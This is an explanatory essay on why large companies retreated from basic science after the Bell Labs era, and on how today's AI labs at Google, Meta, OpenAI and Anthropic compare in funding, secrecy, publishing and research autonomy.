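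Rivals had become quicker to follow up a discovery. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher whom Arora and colleagues quote, compares Xerox's experience with IBM's. When Xerox brought its copying process to market around 1950, hardly anyone else was working on it, so the company could patent a range of related techniques and keep most of the benefit for two decades. In the 1980s, scientists at IBM's Zurich lab discovered materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Within weeks, groups at Bell Labs and several universities had made important further discoveries. If the field had become profitable, IBM would have had to share the money with them. Products also had shorter lives, which left companies less time to earn back the cost of research.

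Companies also had a narrower range of businesses, because from the 1980s investors pressed them to sell those unrelated to their main one. The economist Richard Nelson had argued in 1959 that a company with a broad range of technologies can use the results of research whatever direction it takes. A company with one line of business is more likely to end up like Xerox, with inventions that are more useful to other companies.

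Some investors pressed for cuts more directly, as Trian did at DuPont. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* (2026) links campaigns by activist hedge funds to a decline in companies' science, especially work published in high-impact journals. Such campaigns seem to cut important research as well as weak projects. But impatient shareholders are unlikely to be the main cause of the overall decline. Arora and colleagues found that in European companies from 1997 to 2007, papers fell at about the same rate in private companies, which have no share price to protect, as in listed ones.

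Meanwhile, companies could more easily get inventions from outside. Universities' share of American research rose from 24 percent in 1985 to 34 percent in 2015. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own and license inventions from federally funded work, and venture capital helped their scientists start companies. Antitrust enforcement also relaxed in the 1980s, so large companies could again grow by buying others. These changes led to a division of innovative labour, in which universities do the research, start-ups build on it, and large companies develop and sell the products. In a survey of more than 6,000 American companies, 49 percent of those that had introduced a new product between 2007 and 2009 said their most important one had come from outside.

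This supports, with a qualification, the idea that companies originally did science because universities could not. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues) studies changes in federal research budgets that resulted from which politicians sat on congressional committees. It finds that university knowledge affected established companies' R&D only when it reached them as an invention or through a scientist with a doctorate, not through papers alone. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change in the labs' purpose. Many post-war labs helped companies use discoveries made elsewhere, an ability known as absorptive capacity. Companies needed these labs less once universities and start-ups began turning academic discoveries into inventions.

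The government also became a less dependable customer. During the Cold War, it often gave the winner of a research competition the contract to supply the product, without further bidding. Arora and Belenzon report that these non-competitive contracts fell from nearly 60 percent of federal contracts in 1980 to about 30 percent by the mid-1990s. The winner of a research competition could now lose the order to a cheaper supplier.

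### When rivals use the results

Several of these causes affect the same calculation, which Arora, Belenzon and Sheer set out in a model of two competing companies. One company does research, which makes its own inventing cheaper. Some of the knowledge reaches the other company and makes its inventing cheaper too, which reduces the first company's profits. In simple form, research pays if:

own gains − losses from rivals' use > cost of the research

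Suppose a research project would cost $100 million and bring the company $140 million if nobody else could use the results. If rivals would use them and take $60 million of that, the company would be left with $80 million, less than the project's cost, so it would not go ahead. But if the $60 million went to the rivals and their customers, the total benefit would still be $140 million, and society would be $40 million better off with the research.

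To test the model, the economists looked at which patents cited about 800,000 papers that 3,807 American companies published from 1980 to 2015. They counted citations in a company's own patents as internal use and citations in other companies' patents as use by rivals, which they weighted more heavily the more the two companies' markets overlapped. Companies published more when their own patents had cited their earlier papers and less when rivals' patents had.

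A promising new field could distort this comparison by attracting both more research and more rivals. To account for this, the economists used differences in state and federal tax credits, which change how much rivals invent without making the science more promising. The estimated negative effect of rivals' use then became larger. An extra citation from a close rival reduced a company's papers by about two-thirds as much as an extra internal citation increased them, though the economists do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

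Over the period, rivals' patents became about 350 percent more likely to cite a company's papers, while the company's own patents became about 150 percent more likely to do so. Arora and colleagues calculate that the difference could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in publications. That figure is probably too high, because they multiply the effect of a 1 percent increase in citations by 350, a method that is accurate only for small changes. Compounding the same estimates gives a fall in papers of about 13 percent, whereas papers relative to sales fell by about 60 percent. Spillovers to rivals were probably one cause of the decline, but not the largest.

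### Was the change a loss?

Arora and colleagues point out that American productivity grew fastest when corporate labs were flourishing. Output per hour rose by 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. But the slowdown began around 1970, more than a decade before most companies began withdrawing from science, so the withdrawal can't have started it.

The break-up of AT&T is evidence that an industry can become more inventive when the owner of its leading lab loses its monopoly. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in the technologies Bell worked on with patents in similar technologies it did not work on. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (margin of error 7 to 31 percent). Bell's own patents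 fell by 24 percent, but the number of its most important ones did not fall. The industry's R&D spending also rose, which makes it less likely that companies were just patenting more of what they already did.

Unlike the 1956 decree, the break-up left the local telephone companies free to buy equipment from AT&T's competitors. The share they bought from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, so other companies now had customers for new equipment.

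This is good evidence that AT&T's monopoly had held back invention, but weaker evidence about the loss of science. The main estimates cover patents filed up to 1990, when AT&T still owned Bell Labs and its scientists were still doing basic physics. Any harm from ending that research would have taken longer to appear.

The most direct evidence on whether this withdrawal affected science concerns translation, the turning of scientific findings into working products and processes. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) measures translation by how often patents cite scientific papers. It finds that translation of novel science fell, and that the fall was correlated with large companies' withdrawal from science, especially the physical sciences. But companies may have left some fields because the science there had become harder to use,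 so the correlation doesn't show that their withdrawal caused the fall.

An earlier study, cited in the 2019 paper, gives some reason to think that company labs make science easier to use. Michaël Bikard looked at cases in which a company and a university had made the same discovery, and found that the company's paper was 23 percent more likely to attract citations. Since the discovery was the same, the difference can't be due to companies choosing more useful topics.

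Translation of research into products improved in fields that venture-backed start-ups entered, mostly the life sciences and information technology. In chemicals and materials, both start-ups and large companies stayed away, and Arora and Belenzon suggest that the two are connected. A start-up with a new material usually needs a large company to buy it or help it build a factory. If few large companies still do research in the field, few can judge what the start-up has, and those few can bargain for a low price. Investors who expect this have little reason to fund the start-up.

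## How the AI labs at Google, OpenAI and Meta compare

A large AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a company in its own right, and so is its rival Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

### Who pays

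Of the three companies, Google has the income most like AT&T's. Its parent, Alphabet, took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of it from Google Search, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the same quarter, nearly all of it from Facebook, Instagram and its other apps.

Alphabet and Meta long paid for AI out of advertising profits, but those profits no longer cover the spending. Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on data centres, servers and chips for AI, reached $51.4 billion in the quarter. That was 121 percent of the cash its businesses generated, as Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company also borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Meta spent $34.9 billion and ended the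 quarter $2.1 billion short. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta plans to create a new class of stock to help pay for AI. These sums are not research budgets and can't be compared directly with the budget of Bell Labs, because the same data centres train new models and run existing ones for customers.

OpenAI relies on sales and investors. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, not counting the shares it gives its staff. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, though the two companies count revenue differently. Selling models may therefore be able to support a lab without an older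 business behind it.

AT&T could recover the cost of Bell Labs from telephone customers whether or not the research succeeded. No regulator guarantees Google's profits in this way, and AI might reduce them if people ask a chatbot instead of searching. Google's spending is therefore partly defensive, as General Electric's was when chemists in Europe threatened its light bulb. OpenAI has no older business to protect or fall back on.

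### Distance from products

Google once had two AI labs. Google Brain started inside the company and worked closely with its product teams. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had more independence and took on long scientific projects. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two labs as Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. The merged lab's main task became developing Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

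In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu described delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap" as the primary focus in a message quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). DeepMind engineers interviewed for Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) said the lab was losing its separation from the rest of Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

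DeepMind has also broken up the AlphaFold team. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific work, said that the lab had spent nine years organising projects around "grand challenges" but that "the strategy has evolved", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some of the researchers moved to Gemini, and others to work on enzymes, genomics or nuclear fusion. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out that AlphaFold had largely done what it was built for and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. Breaking up the team is therefore weak evidence of a retreat from science, compared with the pressure to put Gemini first.

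Meta's shift went further. In 2013 the company, then called Facebook, set up a lab now known as Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) and hired the computer scientist Yann LeCun to lead it. FAIR published freely and gave away its software, including PyTorch, a set of tools for building neural networks that OpenAI adopted in 2020. In 2025 Meta created Superintelligence Labs to catch up with its rivals. That October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building its most capable models. LeCun, who had long argued that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, announced in November that he was leaving to found a start-up. In October 2026 Superintelligence Labs released Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model, or one that ranks with the most capable.

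OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit lab that aimed to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it needed more money for computing than donors would give. It became a product company in 2022 with ChatGPT. OpenAI has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026 and now makes most of its sales to businesses, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

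Researchers at Bell Labs also worked close to products, but some could spend years on a question. The AI labs seem to be giving researchers less time. One example is Anthropic's interpretability team, whose work is some way from any product. It studies what happens inside neural networks, and for years it hoped to explain them completely. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a move towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The reasons were scientific as well as practical. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models. Even so, an 18-month limit would have ruled out Bell Labs' search for a semiconductor switch, which took about ten years to produce the transistor.

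### The Transformer and the PARC comparison

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the design of a neural network called the Transformer. Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer processes the words together and calculates how much each one affects the meaning of the others, so it can use "river" to interpret "bank" several words away. Because many chips can share these calculations, companies could train much larger models on much more text. OpenAI used the design for its GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models and then for ChatGPT.

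People often compare Google's handling of the Transformer with Xerox PARC, whose ideas Apple put into the Macintosh. The comparison holds up to 2022. Google used Transformers where they suited its existing business, for example to help its search engine interpret queries, much as Xerox profited from the laser printer. A chatbot suited that business less well, because it answers questions without sending people to a page of links and advertisements. Google changed its priorities only after a rival succeeded with ChatGPT, whose appearance led Google to declare a "code red".

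Xerox never found a large market for its computers, but Google caught up within three years. Nolan reports that Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025 and that OpenAI then declared its own code red. Google fell behind again in 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates. Engineers blamed managers for not prioritizing coding enough, even though it had become the basis of many new AI products. But by the autumn Google had Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models, and its Gemini app had reached a billion users.

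Google could recover because it designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and can put a new model into products that billions of people already use. That vertical integration is closer to AT&T's position than to that of Xerox, which had no equivalent in computing. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could therefore do well even without the best model, whereas having it was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google still lost its head start, and other companies built large businesses on its discovery. But not all of their revenue is Google's loss, since OpenAI, like the companies that came out of PARC, also had to find a product that people would pay for.

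### Publishing less

Google has since become more careful about what research it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a tougher internal review. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher from that report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on flaws in OpenAI's. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the rules would stifle innovation elsewhere.

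OpenAI had already gone further. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes similarly thin documentation for models from Google and Meta.

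For a time Meta took the opposite course with its Llama models. From 2023 it released them with open weights, publishing the trained models' numerical parameters so that others could run and alter them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained in 2024 that Meta could do this because its business did not depend on selling access to models. The same reasoning helps explain why AT&T could teach other companies to make transistors, although AT&T also faced an antitrust suit. In July 2025, as Meta began spending far more on its models, Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it chose to release. A week later OpenAI became slightly more open, releasing two open-weight models that were less capable than its best.

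Open-weight models nevertheless remain close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails the best public closed models by about three months. The best American one, from Amazon rather than Meta, trails by about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's would have mattered little to a physicist at Bell Labs, but it is a long delay when rivals can catch up within months.

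The small gap also suggests that withholding papers and weights does not keep knowledge inside a lab for long. Staff take some of it with them when they leave. Of the research and advanced engineering staff who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight inventors, left for OpenAI in June 2026. Companies have more reason to pay for research when rivals gain less from it, so secrecy might help the research last, but only by reducing the benefit to everyone else.

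### Science and the people who do it

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies produced basic science that few companies had attempted for decades. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes how Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the fastest way to multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n to the power 2.25 steps, and no method can do essentially better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

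Neither company needed these theorems for a product. A famous proof advertises the model that found it, just as Davisson's Nobel Prize helped Bell Labs recruit, but the publicity doesn't make the research less valuable. The more important limitation is that mathematics requires only computers and people. Companies' withdrawal from research did the most damage in the physical sciences, where researchers have to make and measure materials, and these proofs are not evidence that companies are returning to that work.

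AI researchers also have more power over their employers than most scientists in the old labs had. Bell Labs could forbid Karl Jansky to pursue radio astronomy, and physicists hired during the Depression had few other places to go. The most sought-after AI researchers can now get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and join a rival if they are unhappy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how they have used this power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support state laws on transparency and independent audits. OpenAI says it took its positions because its technology is advancing so quickly.

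This power has limits. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. At Google, more than 580 employees signed a letter opposing a deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, but the company had already signed the deal. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued against the deal internally for months and then resigned. Researchers seem to have the most influence when losing them would hurt the company most, which gives star scientists a say but does not protect research that only the people doing it value.

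### Could an AI company be the next Bell Labs?

The essay *The Next Bell Labs* argues that an AI company could build a lab like Bell Labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have money, scientists and, above all, computing power that universities can't match, and the essay compares their control of computing to AT&T's telephone monopoly. AI is also useful in nearly every science. Bell Labs officially worked only on communications, but that field was broad enough to include solid-state physics, and AI might allow a lab a similar range of research. The essay proposes that such a lab reserve 15 percent of its computing time for exploratory work and publish most of what it finds. It treats the companies' existing fellowships and small grants as early signs of something larger, but presents the lab itself only as a possibility.

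One reply is that the companies' research is narrower than it looks. Bell Labs employed chemists, metallurgists and physicists who ran experiments, while the AI labs mostly employ people who build and test models. The best counterexample is DeepMind, which works on proteins, materials and fusion. Zeki's figures show it gaining staff in machine learning for science, but that work competes with Gemini for people and computers.

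Another reply is that these companies have rivals, whereas AT&T had a monopoly. That difference is also part of why Brian Potter doubts that anyone could rebuild Bell Labs. The essay acknowledges that companies funded the old labs from their own revenue, while AI companies still depend on investors. It counts Alphabet's free cash flow of more than $70 billion a year among the industry's resources. By September 2026, the twelve-month figure had fallen to $19.7 billion because Alphabet was spending so much on competing in AI. Rivalry makes it harder to pay for work that may take ten years, though it does not make an industry less inventive, and American patenting in telecommunications rose after AT&T's break-up.

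The main difference is that an AI company's research is its product. AT&T sold telephone calls, and most of its physicists' discoveries helped with that only indirectly. When OpenAI's researchers find a better way to train a model, customers can be paying for the result within months. An AI company therefore has a much stronger reason to fund research than DuPont had to fund Purity Hall, and it would fall behind at once if it cut that research. It also has a stronger reason to keep its results secret and to neglect questions that have no bearing on the next model. On this view, the AI labs may be more durable than Bell Labs but share less of their research.

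Some founders have concluded that they need new organisations. Quartz lists several that invoke Bell Labs, including Episteme, a San Francisco venture backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. It doubts that investors would pay for open-ended research without the current enthusiasm for AI, and notes that the White House proposed deep cuts to federal research at the same time.

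Periodic Labs is the clearest attempt to apply AI to the physical sciences. Liam Fedus, a former head of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led work on new materials at DeepMind, founded it in 2025 and raised $300 million. Their AI model reads the literature and simulates possible materials. Robots then make the promising ones by mixing and heating powders. The company trains the model further on the measurements, including those from failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. The main goal is a material that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than any now known.

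The founders insist that Periodic is a business whose sales will pay for the science, and it reportedly has customers in the semiconductor industry. In *Periodic Labs*, a profile published by a venture capital firm's research arm, Maini (2026) warns that several years without a clear result would make it hard to raise more money. Periodic hopes to sell to manufacturers whose own researchers already design and test materials by hand, so its prospects depend partly on how much corporate research has survived.
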